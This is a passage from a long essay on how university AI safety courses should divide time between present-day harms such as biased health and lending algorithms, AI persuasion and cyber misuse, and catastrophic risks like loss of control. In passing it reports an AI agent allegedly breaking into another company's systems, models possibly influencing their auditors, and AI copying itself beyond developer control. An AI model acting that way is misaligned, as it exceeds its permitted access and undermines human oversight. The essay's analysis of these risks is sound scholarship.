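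Stanford students could have taken both kinds of course in one academic year, since the safety course ran in autumn and CS182 in winter, but no published enrolment figures seem to show how many did. CS182 is also listed under communication, philosophy, political science and two other subjects. Reich and Sahami designed it partly for students from the humanities, social sciences and law, many of whom may not have the background for a technical safety course.

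Stanford students can learn ethics outside the safety course if they choose to, but whether they actually do is unproven. At universities where ethics gets only an hour or two inside another computing course, the claim that students can learn it elsewhere is mostly false. Departments could make it true by requiring an ethics course before or alongside the safety course. An instructor who can't arrange that could at least ask students on the first day whether they have taken one.

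### The case from the ethics side

Some ethics scholars also want to keep the two subjects apart, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think the existential framing is wrong and that their field would suffer if it became a unit in another field's course.

Timnit Gebru, co-author of the face-analysis study, argued in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that money from effective altruists was steering AI research in ways that hurt marginalised groups. She also objected to the movement's campus chapters "developing curricula and teaching classes on AI safety at elite universities like Stanford".

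She later developed the criticism with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once belonged to the longtermist movement, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a person can) to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that people pursuing this goal use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, since it's possible to develop safety protocols for these. In a conversation with Torres in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said of the movement's influence, "they're actually preventing me from doing my job".

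The linguist Emily Bender, who has written with Gebru, denies that the two fields have split. In a 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, she objected to journalists who called the disagreement a "schism", because that word implies that a single whole once existed. On this view, a combined course wouldn't reunite anything. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies. She describes AI as, among other things, an ideology "of oppression and control rather than liberation". That position would be hard to fit into a two-session ethics unit in a course on making AI safe.

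Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, fears that "safe AI" will leave activists with audits and evaluations, and little room to challenge surveillance or the treatment of workers. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) draws a parallel with American civil rights, based on a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Reformers then concentrated on improving police procedure, and found it harder to challenge violence that the law allowed.

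Chen was writing about policy, but his worry applies to syllabi too. A fairness session in a safety course would probably teach students to measure and reduce a hiring model's error rates. The class might never discuss whether the firm should use software to rank people at all. Reich and Sahami have room for that kind of question, and assign a paper called "Against Predictive Optimization" in the first week.

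These scholars don't support separation in quite the same sense as Yudkowsky. Gebru objects to the safety course itself, even if it is taught separately from ethics. The two sides agree only that ethics shouldn't be a unit within AI safety.

The origins of an idea also don't settle whether it's true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, students still need to know whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen or escape human control. Häggström complains that critics of existential risk rarely explain where the arguments for it fail. Bender does offer a substantive reason for doubt, arguing that language models only output likely next words and that people mistake this for reasoning. Häggström already thought in 2024 that GPT-4's behaviour made it hard to insist that only biological brains could be intelligent, and models have improved a great deal since. Chen's argument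 doesn't depend on this dispute, and would still be a reason to teach fairness separately if superintelligence arrived next year.

### What each group of students would miss

The obvious objection to teaching the subjects separately is that each group of students would not learn the other's subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar arrangement among researchers, which they call "compartmentalized coexistence". One group works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. They grant that this helps keep both subjects visible and maintain a coalition. But problems that belong to both fields can be neglected, and researchers in each field may redo work already done in the other.

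Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous chemistry questions, and the chatbot also starts refusing harmless questions from people who write in a minority dialect. A safety student might measure only how many attacks the chatbot blocks, and an ethics student might measure only how unequal the refusals are. The company needs someone who understands that changing what the chatbot refuses affects both.

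Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers to measure how separate the two research communities are. According to bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, they found that 83.1% of collaboration stays within one community or the other, and that 5% of papers account for 85% of the exchange between them. Without the top 1% of authors who bridge the gap, the connection would disappear. These figures suggest that students who miss the other subject at university are unlikely to come across it later through their co-authors. They don't show that separate courses caused the division, or that combined courses would repair it.

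Ignorance can also lead to caricature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two sides avoid each other, people come to believe that all safety researchers are committed longtermists, or that AI ethics is just algorithmic fairness. When Salleb-Aouissi's students asked whether AI could harm humanity or escape control, she told them they didn't need to worry about a future superintelligence to see harm, because "the harm is happening right now". She is right about present harm, but that doesn't answer their question. If Columbia's ethics course is the only one they take, they may never hear the case that Hinton or Häggström would make.

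Supporters of separation can answer much of this objection without giving up a quarter of the course. Reich and Sahami's course centres on ethics and policy but includes a unit on frontier AI, with its potential risks and national security concerns. A safety instructor could do the reverse and spend one session of 24 on Gebru and Torres, Chen, and the conflict between group and individual fairness. Students would then at least know what the other course is about and why some of its teachers distrust the safety course.

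## The case for giving present-day harms a large share of the course

People who hold the broad-course view want students to spend weeks on present-day harms, so one session in 24 would not satisfy them. But most of their arguments come from debates about research and public policy, and an argument can be right about what a government should fund without helping an instructor much in deciding what to teach.

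### Harms that have already happened

The simplest argument is that AI has already hurt people, so a course about preventing serious harm from AI can't reasonably treat those harms as just an introduction to possible future ones.

Some of the alleged present-day harms of AI are already the subject of lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that each state filed in its own courts, but that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

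On the same day, a legal advocacy group filed four more suits for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. Florida had sued in June, and larger states have since filed suits too. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a suit over harmful advice and a chatbot that is allegedly addictive to children. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) covers another, from November. People and states are already suing over present-day harms, while no one is suing over human extinction.

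A complaint states what one side hopes to prove, so a class should treat most of this as allegation. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may date from before August, when the company released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous, and a watchdog group has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

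OpenAI does admit one of the incidents the states cite, in which one of its AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The best-established item in the complaints is therefore also the one closest to loss of control. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving AI models unless someone can show they are aligned with human values.

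The states' complaints don't separate present-day harm from catastrophe, partly because they rely on consumer protection law. A claim under that law depends on whether a company misled its customers, which it can do about suicide, tax advice or rogue agents. The suits would make a good case study for a policy session, but they don't show that these dangers share a technical cause.

Documented harms have an advantage in the classroom because students can check whether a remedy worked. For example, they can test the version of ChatGPT for teenagers against complaints about the earlier version, but they have no similar way to test a plan for containing a superintelligence.

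But the fact that a harm is documented doesn't determine how many sessions it should get. Flu kills people every winter, yet a course on pandemic preparedness can reasonably spend most of its time on viruses that haven't emerged. Leaving flu out would be odd in a course on infectious disease. The argument from documented harm is strongest for instructors who already accept the wide definition of AI safety, and it gives the others little reason to change their minds.

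The lawsuits also make a much stronger case for covering some present-day harms than others. Discrimination isn't among the main allegations that Bernard and Hendrix describe. An instructor who planned a course around these lawsuits would probably add sessions on mental health, which Harvard and Stanford already cover, and on children's data. For bias, there is older and firmer evidence that doesn't depend on a court ruling. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates of face-analysis software themselves.

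### What safety researchers publish

Plenty of people make AI systems safer without thinking much about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that recent discussion leaves these people out, because it suggests that anyone working on AI safety must take existential threats seriously. They see three potential drawbacks to this framing:

- It may exclude researchers who are committed to AI safety but approach it from a different angle.
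- The public may come to believe that AI safety is only about existential scenarios.
- People who doubt predictions of existential risk may resist safety measures altogether.

One literature review examined what AI safety researchers work on. It searched two large indexes of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added another 117. Two stages of reading narrowed these to 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, which the review sorted into eight types of risk.

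The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers. A typical paper might be about how to keep an image classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The next largest group dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and systems whose inner workings nobody understands. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with work on agents that tamper with their own reward signal. Kasirzadeh (2025) says in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk.

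Some of this result comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so searching for it turns up many papers about noisy data. The review also leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps and warn that the search ended on 1 November 2023. That was less than a year after ChatGPT came out and before most of the experiments on scheming in language models. One of the four clusters of terms they found centres on supervised learning, with techniques such as support vector machines and random forests, which are much older than the language models that current safety courses mostly cover.

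The review is good evidence that a large literature on making ordinary AI systems safe existed by 2023, but much weaker evidence of how safety researchers divide their time today.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review also supports teaching about bias less strongly than its title suggests. None of its eight types of risk is discrimination, although the discussion mentions bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't search for "fairness" or "bias", and they excluded papers whose contributions were specific to a narrow application. That rule probably removed many audits of hiring or policing software. The literature they found is broad mainly in that it covers a lot of engineering. An instructor who divided sessions in proportion to these papers would spend weeks on noisy data and might never cover biased hiring tools.

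The main reply to this argument is that nobody would design a course to match the number of papers on each subject. Most medical research has nothing to do with surgery, but that doesn't make a course on surgery misleading. The number of papers on a subject depends on what funders pay for and what journals accept, as well as on how much the subject matters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw conclusions about how people should frame the field, and they stress that they don't want to diminish critical work on existential risk.

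The three drawbacks could matter for a course even so. A student who wants to make medical software reliable might read a syllabus full of superintelligence and decide that the subject isn't for her. The review can't show how often this happens, since counting papers doesn't reveal who stayed away. Surveys of researchers come closer to measuring it. An instructor could also keep this student without a session on discrimination, by teaching robustness and testing, which safety courses already cover at length.

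Kasirzadeh answers the objection that learning fixes for today's systems is a waste of time because they won't scale to superintelligence. She points out that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades, as engineers learned from failures. She wants AI to have something like aviation's confidential database of near misses.

Aviation had those decades because people were always left to investigate each crash. The analogy is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Yudkowsky. It works better for less severe incidents, and a session on reporting incidents would be useful to almost any student who goes on to work at an AI company.

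### The distraction argument

Some critics think that talking about extinction makes present problems harder to solve. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that a focus on extinction "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from work on surveillance, disinformation and other pressing risks. They were responding to a 2023 statement in which prominent researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

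They argue that resources and attention are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what to focus on, so attention tends to gather in one place. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would "divert attention and resources from current AI safety concerns", such as privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which could be an existential catastrophe but gets relatively little money because it is so unlikely.

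They also think that rules designed for one kind of risk may make the other worse. Limits on the open release of AI models could help prevent a system from escaping human control, but could also make it harder to promote transparency or stop a few companies from becoming monopolies.

Others who make this argument are more suspicious of who benefits from talk of catastrophic AI risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete, attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. In it, Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, complains that tech executives use their letters about AI to limit whose expertise counts. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, highlights conflicts of interest when "tech luminaries" lead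 public debates on ethics.

These critics object to how much attention existential risk gets relative to other concerns, but none of them asks researchers to stop studying it. Richards and colleagues say that some of this research is worthwhile, and *AI and the falling sky* proposes taking existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns.

The distraction is real only if work on extinction risk takes money, people or attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets, for example, takes nothing from fairness research by funding work on extinction risk. Richards and colleagues admit that talk of rogue AI at least draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. Kasirzadeh sees value in this focus, but thinks it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. Settling whether there is a distraction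 would require evidence about where money and people would otherwise have gone. Experiments on whether extinction warnings make readers less concerned about present harms are relevant to public attention, but they don't measure changes in funding.

A course has a fixed number of sessions, so each session on scheming is one the class can't spend on privacy. The distraction argument's most doubtful premise, that the total is fixed, is therefore true of a syllabus. But supporters of separate courses use the same reasoning to object to the time that six sessions on present-day harms would take from other topics. Limited time forces the instructor to choose, but it doesn't favour either choice.

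The argument also depends on the claim that extinction from rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". Someone who agrees with Häggström or Yudkowsky about the danger could accept everything Richards and colleagues say about finite resources and still conclude that universities should spend less time on bias.

That further claim also needs updating. Richards and colleagues called the threat of extinction by rogue AI purely hypothetical. They listed checkpoints that would show the threat becoming more serious, such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making. The Hugging Face break-in does not come close to any of these. But AI agents that break into other companies' systems are no longer hypothetical, and a class that reads the article now should hear about them.

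The argument also fits existing courses poorly, since the four safety courses counted earlier gave more sessions to present-day harms than to catastrophic risk. If anything is taking time from bias in those courses, it's the general technical methods that fill much of the schedule.

### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks lesser harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, so it may be wrong to treat bias and extinction as rivals for course time. If she's right, an instructor who cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to teach some of these harms.

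She uses "decisive" for the usual picture of existential risk, in which catastrophe comes as one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring everything else and at preventing people from switching it off. A single system causes the disaster, its effects reach every part of society, and nothing slows it down.

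On the "accumulative" picture, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse that people can't reverse. It happens in roughly five steps:

1. Several different AI systems each do local damage. None of them threatens civilisation by itself.
2. The damage spreads along particular connections. Mass unemployment might unsettle politics, for example, much as the failure of one power station can overload others.
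3. Damage from different sources interacts and grows. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
4. Society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade away.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off the collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already fragile financial markets, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they read or the institutions that govern them, attempts to restore order fail. Countries can't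 coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The two kinds of risk call for different policies. Decisive risks need central control, which Kasirzadeh compares to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks need many separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. Comparing these approaches would make a good policy session in almost any safety course.

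She considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread quickly, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example of permanent damage, since economies and daily life largely recovered.

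The second objection is that the model is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh sees its complexity as an advantage, because the real world is complicated too and people can use the model to decide what to monitor. But monitoring requires thresholds for how much damage is too much, and she leaves those to later research. She also hopes that others will test the hypothesis with computer simulations. The 2040 story describes an accumulative catastrophe in some detail, but it doesn't establish how probable one is.

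### Which harms could accumulate

The accumulative hypothesis is a good reason for researchers to study how risks interact, and Kasirzadeh wants them to give this as much attention as the ways a superintelligence might fail. But she also notes that not all social risks have existential implications, so anyone using the hypothesis to design a syllabus has to make a separate case for each harm.

One rough test is to remove a harm from the 2040 story and see what changes. There might be no blackout without the weak cybersecurity, and people might cooperate well enough to restore order if there were no disinformation. These two harms have a decent claim to several sessions in a course on catastrophic risk, and an attack on the power grids of three continents would count as catastrophic misuse anyway.

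Discrimination's role in the story is less clear. It appears as profiling by surveillance systems, which treats people unjustly and worsens inequality, but the blackouts, market crashes and wars would apparently follow in much the same way if the profiling were fair. A better argument may be that people repeatedly treated unfairly by welfare or policing software might stop trusting the government, and then ignore its instructions in an emergency. That is plausible, but someone would have to show that the loss of trust is large and lasting, and that AI adds much to existing distrust.

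Even if the argument succeeded, it would fit poorly with the broad-course view, which says that present-day harms deserve time for their own sake. An instructor who teaches about discrimination only because it might contribute to the collapse of civilisation would have no reason to teach about the kinds that won't. Yet a qualified borrower whom a bank's software rejects because of her race loses the loan whether or not that kind of discrimination makes collapse more likely.

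## The case for teaching present-day harms that share a mechanism with catastrophic risk

On the shared-mechanism view, a present-day harm belongs in an AI safety course if a dangerous future system could fail for the same reason, or if the same remedy works against both. This view connects small harms to catastrophe through their causes, rather than through their consequences as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does. An instructor can therefore teach a case of discrimination without claiming that it might lead to the collapse of civilisation or forecasting how a collapse would happen.

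Teaching these harms is attractive to an instructor with only twelve sessions. If one case shows students both how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal and how hospitals underserve Black patients, it covers two subjects in the time of one. The course also stays coherent, because everything in it is about how AI systems fail and what to do about it. Both advantages depend on the mechanisms being the same, which is much more true of some harms than of others.

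### Whether a problem gets worse with scale

Barak suggested a question in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that could help an instructor choose. He noted that AI systems keep growing in the data and computing power they use, in their capabilities, and in how widely people rely on them. He wanted students to ask of every safety concern, "is this a problem that would get better or worse with scale", and to ask the same about every remedy.

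Barak meant this as a question to discuss throughout the course, but it also works reasonably well as a rule for selecting topics. Fraud with cloned voices would qualify, since better models produce more convincing voices. The face-analysis software that misclassified darker-skinned women might not, because more varied training photos would probably reduce its errors.

The rule has two weaknesses. One is that a problem can shrink as a system becomes more capable but grow as it is used more widely, so whether it gets worse depends on which kind of growth is meant. For example, a hiring program might improve so that it wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants instead of 10%. If one firm used the old version and a thousand firms use the new one, the program now wrongly rejects far more people, and every firm may reject the same qualified applicant.

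The other weakness is that two problems can get worse with scale for unrelated reasons. Larger AI systems use more electricity and are also harder to supervise, but a session on electricity use won't teach students about supervision. An instructor therefore also has to ask whether the explanation or the remedy carries over from one problem to the other.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

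Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

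Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with the medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

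The software didn't use race as an input. It was biased because its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, so cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' attitudes, and distrust of the health system. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) calls this a well-known case of label bias, in which the outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one people care about.

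An alignment researcher would recognise most of this as a misspecified objective:

| Part of the problem | In the health algorithm |
|---|---|
| What people wanted | Find the patients with the greatest need for care |
| What they told the system to predict | Next year's medical costs |
| Why the stand-in looked reasonable | Sicker patients cost more on average |
| Where it came apart from the goal | Black patients received less care for the same illnesses |
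| Why ordinary tests missed the failure | The software predicted costs about equally well for both races |
| What reduced the harm | A different prediction target |

The test results are probably the most useful part for a safety course. At the median risk score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the software against its own target, cost, would have found almost no bias. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that predicting costs accurately necessarily means being racially biased on health. More data and computing power would therefore not have fixed the problem, and selling the software to more hospitals would have spread it, so the case passes the test set by Barak's question.

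In the study, doctors also corrected only a small part of the software's bias, even though they could see the patients' records. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from each band.

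The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the data or training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The analogy with catastrophic risk also gets weaker here. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had an independent measure of health, but people might have no such measure for the work of a system that knows more than they do. The health software also only ranked patients. It didn't search for loopholes, as the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did when it switched off its vision, and it had no way to hide its mistakes. Students can therefore learn from the case how a sensible target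 can go wrong, but not how a capable system might exploit one. An instructor would need other examples for that, and could reasonably use them in the same session.

Students can investigate the case themselves, since Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and a synthetic version of the data. They also don't need a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that could identify the least biased of three prediction targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

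### A conflict between two kinds of fairness

Not all unfairness comes from a bad target. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and wants the model to be equally reliable for two groups of people. One formula limits what it can achieve:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
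- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly flags.

You can get the formula by counting people. The model correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the defaulters. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of reliable borrowers gives the false positive rate and introduces the factor p/(1 − p), the ratio of defaulters to reliable borrowers.

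Now suppose that half of group A would default, but only a fifth of group B. The bank makes sure that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

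Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups (equal PPV), and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each (equal FNR). Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be denied a loan as one in group B. The bank could equalise the false positive rates, but then PPV or FNR would have to differ between the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a growing recognition that no model can satisfy all such conditions at once, which is partly why they chose the measure most relevant to how hospitals used the scores.

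The answer to the scale question is mixed here. If a better model raised PPV to 0.95 and left FNR at 0.2, the false positive rates would drop to about 4.2% and 1.1%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about three, and far fewer reliable borrowers would be wrongly flagged. But those in group A would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. The disparity disappears only if the model never flags a reliable borrower or the groups default at the same rate.

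This is a different kind of problem from the one in the health software. The bank's model is optimized for the goal the bank gave it, and no better target exists, so people have to decide which kind of equality matters more. The two problems can occur together. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. A difference in recorded base rates may therefore itself reflect label bias. But the conflict between the two kinds of equality would remain if the records were perfect and the true rates differed.

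A supporter of the shared-mechanism view could reply that alignment involves conflicting values too, because designers and users don't all intend the same things. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't satisfy them all on religion or politics. If that's right, the bank's dilemma is a small, exact version of a problem that builders of far more powerful systems will also face.

Some research supports this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics overlap most directly on value alignment. Moral reasoning was a topic in about 31% of the papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, but in only about 10% of papers that ignored the other field. Some of the connecting papers used a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to address an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. In papers that attacked the other field, researchers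 often discussed the same subject but doubted that anyone could combine contested values into a single target.

The reply justifies a session on whose values an AI system should follow, and the bank's dilemma would be a good way to start it. But the reply doesn't make the dilemma a model of catastrophic risk. Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't kill people on a mass scale or escape human control, and the hard part is making sure that it doesn't. Even a perfect compromise between every group's values would be little use to engineers who couldn't get a system to follow any values reliably. "People want different things" is also too broad a mechanism to organize a course around, since it would cover tax policy as easily as fairness.

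### Where misuse today resembles catastrophic misuse

Present-day harms and catastrophic risks overlap most in misuse, because the same ability can serve a petty criminal, a hostile government or an out-of-control AI system.

Persuasion is a good example. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy in text conversations. The human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. In another of the paper's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

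The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this ability could help people run scams and spread disinformation, and that misaligned AI systems could use the same ability to influence their auditors.

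Two results make this less alarming. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

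A class could discuss whether this should also reassure people who worry about loss of control. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system that can't yet act in the world persuades people to act for it. Tadepalli finds no evidence of persuasion by campaigns or anyone else on the scale that the experiments might suggest. But an auditor, unlike a voter, has to read what the system writes. On the other hand, a system with bad intentions would presumably hide its attempts at persuasion, and hidden persuasion had little effect in the field experiment.

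Barak's question is also harder to answer than it seems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail in a model's answers affected persuasion more than the model's size did. Size alone may therefore not make a model much more persuasive, but any influence models have will matter more as people talk to them more often.

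At least one safeguard against harmful persuasion is also used against catastrophic misuse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure what to believe. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Companies also rely on trained refusals to keep models from helping people with biological weapons, so a session on how refusals work and how attackers get around them covers both the minor harm and the catastrophic one.

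Cyberattacks are a clearer case of a danger that grows with capability. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In December 2026, SecurityWeek reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests with real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

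The institute's simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company because they have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also expects the new models to strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. Even so, locking a hospital's files for ransom and shutting down a power grid require many of the same skills, including getting into a network, moving through it and avoiding detection. An AI system would also need these skills to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

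The remedies and their limits overlap just as much. A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor how people use it, but neither works well once anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. The institute found that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. The institute doesn't assume that they will match the most recent jumps in capability.

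The shared-mechanism view is strongest for misuse, but this does little to support teaching about discrimination. A course on catastrophic risk has to cover serious misuse anyway, and an instructor could apply the view consistently by spending three sessions on scams, disinformation and hacking without covering bias.

### Whether separate authors mean separate subjects

Researchers rarely study present-day harms and catastrophic risks together, even though the two seem to have much in common. Two studies have measured this separation in different ways.

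Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and then a language model to select the 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only their safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both, which only 9.5% did. The earlier figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one community covers only authors with at least two papers.

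That figure looks decisive, but some of the others point the other way:

- The keywords divide misuse rather arbitrarily. "AI misuse" is on the safety list, while "disinformation" and "deepfakes" are on the ethics list, so a paper about fake election videos could end up on either side depending on its wording.
- Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% were themselves mixed, which means that about half of the regular authors had used the vocabulary of both fields.
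- Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.
- The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist in any similar network.

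They also left out preprints, which include much of the safety literature. The two fields are probably somewhat separate, since the share of cross-field connections was below the 21.5% that random labels would produce. But the 83.1% figure alone makes the gap look wider than the rest of the data does.

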